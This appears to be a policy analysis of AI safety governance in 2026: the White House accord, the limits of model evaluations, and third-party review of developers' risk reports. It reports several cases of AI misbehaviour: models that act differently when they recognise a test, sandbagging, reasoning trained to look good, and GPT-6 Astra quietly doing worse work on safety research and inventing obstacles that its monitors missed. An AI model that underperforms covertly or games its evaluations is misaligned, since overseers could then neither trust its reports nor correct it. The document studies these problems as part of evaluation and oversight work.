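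### The White House accord

Public pressure was growing when Trump met technology executives on September 29, 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (which the White House lists under SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI.

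Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should set up:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
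- An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

Unlike Executive Order 14409, the accord explicitly covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. But the government does none of the testing. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, which may not involve testing the model directly. An auditor would not need to repeat a company's virology tests to confirm that the company runs them and responds to the results.

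The accord also covers a different group of companies than CAISI's agreements do. Microsoft agreed to CAISI testing in May but is not one of the accord's six companies. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five developers with CAISI agreements in May. A company can therefore promise to hire an auditor without giving a government institute early access to its models.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. In October, he named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force told developers to report security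 incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force cannot itself fine developers that fail to report, whereas California can already fine large developers for failing to report critical safety incidents.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force met the six companies and agreed on the dates below. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) summarises the White House statement that gives these dates.

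| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| | Hire an external auditor |
| | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Semafor reported that the meeting "adds heft" to what it called a nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, at least for the public roadmap. The first deadline requires little of OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have staff who assess their models' risks, but it could require more of a company with less experience of this work.

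Each company's deadline for hiring an auditor also comes a month before its deadline for setting the minimum standards the auditor will check. Each company writes its own standards, so six auditors could approve six quite different levels of protection. The audits themselves have no deadline, so a company could meet every deadline in the table before anyone from outside has completed an audit.

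## How far can the results be trusted?

Six companies have promised to hire auditors, but the auditors may have to rely largely on tests the companies designed themselves. Such tests can mislead even an honest company, because they may not show everything a model can do or may be so easy that every new model passes. Some models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. A company with a product to sell has a reason to interpret doubtful results in its own favour.

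### Scores that are too low

A capability test shows the least a model can do, and better tools can raise its score greatly. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) measured this in *SWE-agent* by testing GPT-4 Turbo on 2,294 real problems from public software projects. The model solved 1.3% of the problems when it received some relevant files and had to write a fix in one go, and 12.5% when it could search the code, edit files and run programs. A tester who tried only the first method would have missed about nine-tenths of the problems it could solve.

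Developers have to get at least as much out of a model as an attacker would, though they do not have to find everything it could ever do. Anthropic adopted this principle in October 2024, when it replaced a rule about using 1% of compute on elicitation with a requirement to match the effort it expected from potential adversaries. A company's specialists will usually get more out of a model than a lone novice would. But the specialists have only weeks to try, while users have as long as the model is on sale, and one user who finds a better method can share it with everyone else. The developer also has to guess how hard an adversary will work.

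### Tests that models have outgrown

A low score on a well-run test is some evidence that a model lacks an ability. Once models score near the maximum, the test can no longer provide that evidence or measure how far their abilities exceed it. Two models could both score 98% even if one can barely do anything harder and the other can do tasks ten times as long. The best models have already outscored human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench.

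Tests of automated AI research have the same problem. According to ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low" in its August 2026 report, but with noticeably less conviction, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

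Testers can write harder tests, but this gets more expensive as models improve. To find out whether a month-long task is a fair test and how well people do it, testers may have to pay skilled people to spend a month on it. The test could then become too easy for new models soon after it is ready.

Anthropic now relies partly on the pace of AI progress instead. Under its policy, models cross the automated research threshold if progress reaches twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Suppose AI tools doubled the pace of progress while a shortage of chips halved it. The overall pace would not change, and under a clarification from July 2026 the models would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that in this case the trend might continue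 rather than accelerate. But the tools would be just as powerful as without the shortage, and progress could speed up suddenly when it ended.

Outsiders can reach a different conclusion from this kind of evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In a separate assessment published the same day, METR noted that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

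When a model outgrows a test for misuse risk, its developer can assume the model is dangerous and apply stronger safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. This is sensible, but it relies more on the safeguards, which can also fail unnoticed. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. According to ai.rud.is, the company retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

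### Results that arrive late

SecureBio had one week between receiving updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra and submitting its final report. That is enough time to rerun automated tests, but not to design a new one in response to a surprising result.

Slower reviews can be out of date by the time they are published. METR published its review of Anthropic's automated research on November 5, almost four months after the date of the models it covered. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. If a company releases a model every six weeks, a careful study that takes three months will be two models behind when it is finished.

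The best defence of short assessments is that successive models are often similar, so most of what testers learned about the last one still applies. GPT-6.2 Astra's biology skills were broadly similar to its predecessors', but an early version answered requests that they had refused. Testers therefore can't assume that a model's safeguards are unchanged because its abilities are.

### Models that recognise a test

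Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. In 2025, Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. If one test example and one real-use example were picked at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test example as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%.

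A model can recognise a test and still do its best, so awareness of being tested does not necessarily distort a capability test. It is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would look safer than it is. Capability scores become misleading if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could then conclude that a dangerous model needs only light protections.

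Developers do not know how common either problem is. Anthropic concedes in its August Risk Report that its models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and evaluation awareness more common.

Testers often look for such signs in a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without writing this down. Training can also make the reasoning weaker evidence of why a model acted as it did, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses Anthropic's disclosure that it had exposed its models' reasoning to grading during training.

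Training a model on examples of a task done well is a fairly good answer to simple underperformance. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that showed an ability only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without it. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover it fully. But these models were not trying to resist the training, and testers may have no good demonstrations of an ability that no human has, or that only people with a security clearance are allowed to discuss.

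### GPT-6 Astra's weaker work on safety research

In November 2026, OpenAI published evidence of covert underperformance in a model it had already released. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they gave it certain kinds of safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capability research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

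The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. Instead, the model did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

Changing the description of a task's purpose can change a model's score on a capability test by more than a third. If a developer had set a warning score of 13% on these tasks, the model would have exceeded it under one description but not the other. The monitors' failure also means that a developer can't rule out underperformance just because its monitors raised no alarm.

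The study does not show that GPT-6 Astra held back on tests of biology or hacking, or that it was hiding its abilities to avoid restrictions. The model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so it could not have underperformed on that test. But a task about weapons might well raise ethical doubts too, even in a version trained not to refuse. Testers can check for this using OpenAI's method, which gives a model the same task with different descriptions and compares the scores. They would still miss a cause of underperformance that they had not thought to vary.

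### When a developer assesses its own model

A developer decides which tests to run, how much effort to put into them and what the results mean. Each decision affects whether it can sell the model. This can bias the results even if nobody falsifies them. For example, a team may look much harder for mistakes behind a result that would delay a release than behind one that would allow it.

Anthropic's record includes evidence against the most cynical version of this worry. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the August report also disclosed that AI agents with access to sensitive resources had operated without monitoring or restrictions. A company concerned only with its image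 would have left that out. Still, readers can't learn from such admissions what else the company knows or what it failed to look for.

Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its Risk Reports and calls this review an experiment. A full review is required only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the report's public version is significantly redacted, which the policy defines as leaving out so much that readers can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions. Anthropic could therefore heavily redact a report on a model with dangerous biology skills without needing a full review, as long as it had concluded that the model was below the automated research threshold.

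The Long-Term Benefit Trust partly closes this gap. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request a public or private review of all or part of any Risk Report. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but the trust must approve them, which gives a body outside the company's management some control over who examines its work.

Reviewers must know how dangerous-capability tests can go wrong, and their organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the review and their managers must not have relatives, romantic partners or housemates who work at Anthropic. Reviewers see the report with almost nothing removed, and assess both its reasoning and Anthropic's redactions. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

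Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to its board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report by the time reviewers receive it, so the reviewers can criticise the decision but may be too late to influence it. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

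Even so, reviews have led to revisions. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and it published a second review after receiving a revised version. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then updated its review to account for changes Anthropic was planning.

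### METR's October review

METR's next review covered misaligned models, the part of the August Risk Report where Anthropic had raised its rating. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason will weaken as models improve, and it depends on capability measurements that are becoming less reliable.

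They were much more critical of the case Anthropic had made, calling it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also lacked confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which makes a finding of low risk less informative. Suppose a method reports "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 70% of the time when it is high. For someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely, a report of "low" raises the chance that the risk really is low only to:

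0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58%

After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version would have been too reassured. This is a strong argument for letting reviewers see unredacted reports, even when they can't repeat everything they learn.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. METR made minor changes after receiving the company's comments and did not change any conclusions. However, Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. They could find weak arguments in that report, but not problems that Anthropic had missed or left out.

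### Letting evaluators inside

Anthropic now gives a METR team much deeper access, similar to an employee's, as it announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

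These terms are a clear improvement, but the two reports METR published on November 5 came with broader restrictions. Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. It heavily redacted the assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research, and said this was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, since a public report that sped up rivals would itself be a safety problem. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they have to take METR's word.

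Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it has no authority Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules for reviewers cover relatives, partners and housemates, but not friends. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors.

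METR's published conclusions are some evidence that these ties have not made it timid. It has called one of Anthropic's central arguments inadequate and questioned whether the company was right about its own early-warning threshold. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its regulator, and Anthropic can decide what to do about any warning METR publishes. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which makes it less dependent on one group's judgement, but none of them can stop a release.

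In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks this discussion puts too much emphasis on checking companies' claims. Cotra, who works at METR but is writing in a personal capacity, argues that most claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify. She would rather have evaluators such as METR investigate the risks themselves and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then try the same safety methods, and outside scientists could judge the evaluators' work. This would partly answer Gyges, because readers who could examine METR's evidence would not need to trust its independence. But they could examine only the evidence that companies allow METR to publish.

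Evaluators have also begun to adopt common standards. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes one called AEF-1, which SecureBio describes as a standard for transparent independent assessments. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio accepted OpenAI's suggestions about how to get the best performance from the model but kept control of its own methods. SecureBio's full technical report describes those methods, the results and their limitations. It also compares the assessment with AEF-1 to show how well it complied, but SecureBio made that comparison itself. Even a transparent assessment can use a test that measures real-world danger poorly.

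### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also learn from talking to a company's employees, who may know about problems that never reach a report. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

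The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can reasonably dismiss people, including safety staff, for mishandling secrets. The two accounts may also conflict less than they seem to, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule during a conversation that really was part of the job.

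Whatever OpenAI's reasons, employees who are unsure which conversations could get them fired are likely to tell evaluators less. Anthropic says it encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a rule on what its staff may tell outside evaluators and who can approve exceptions.
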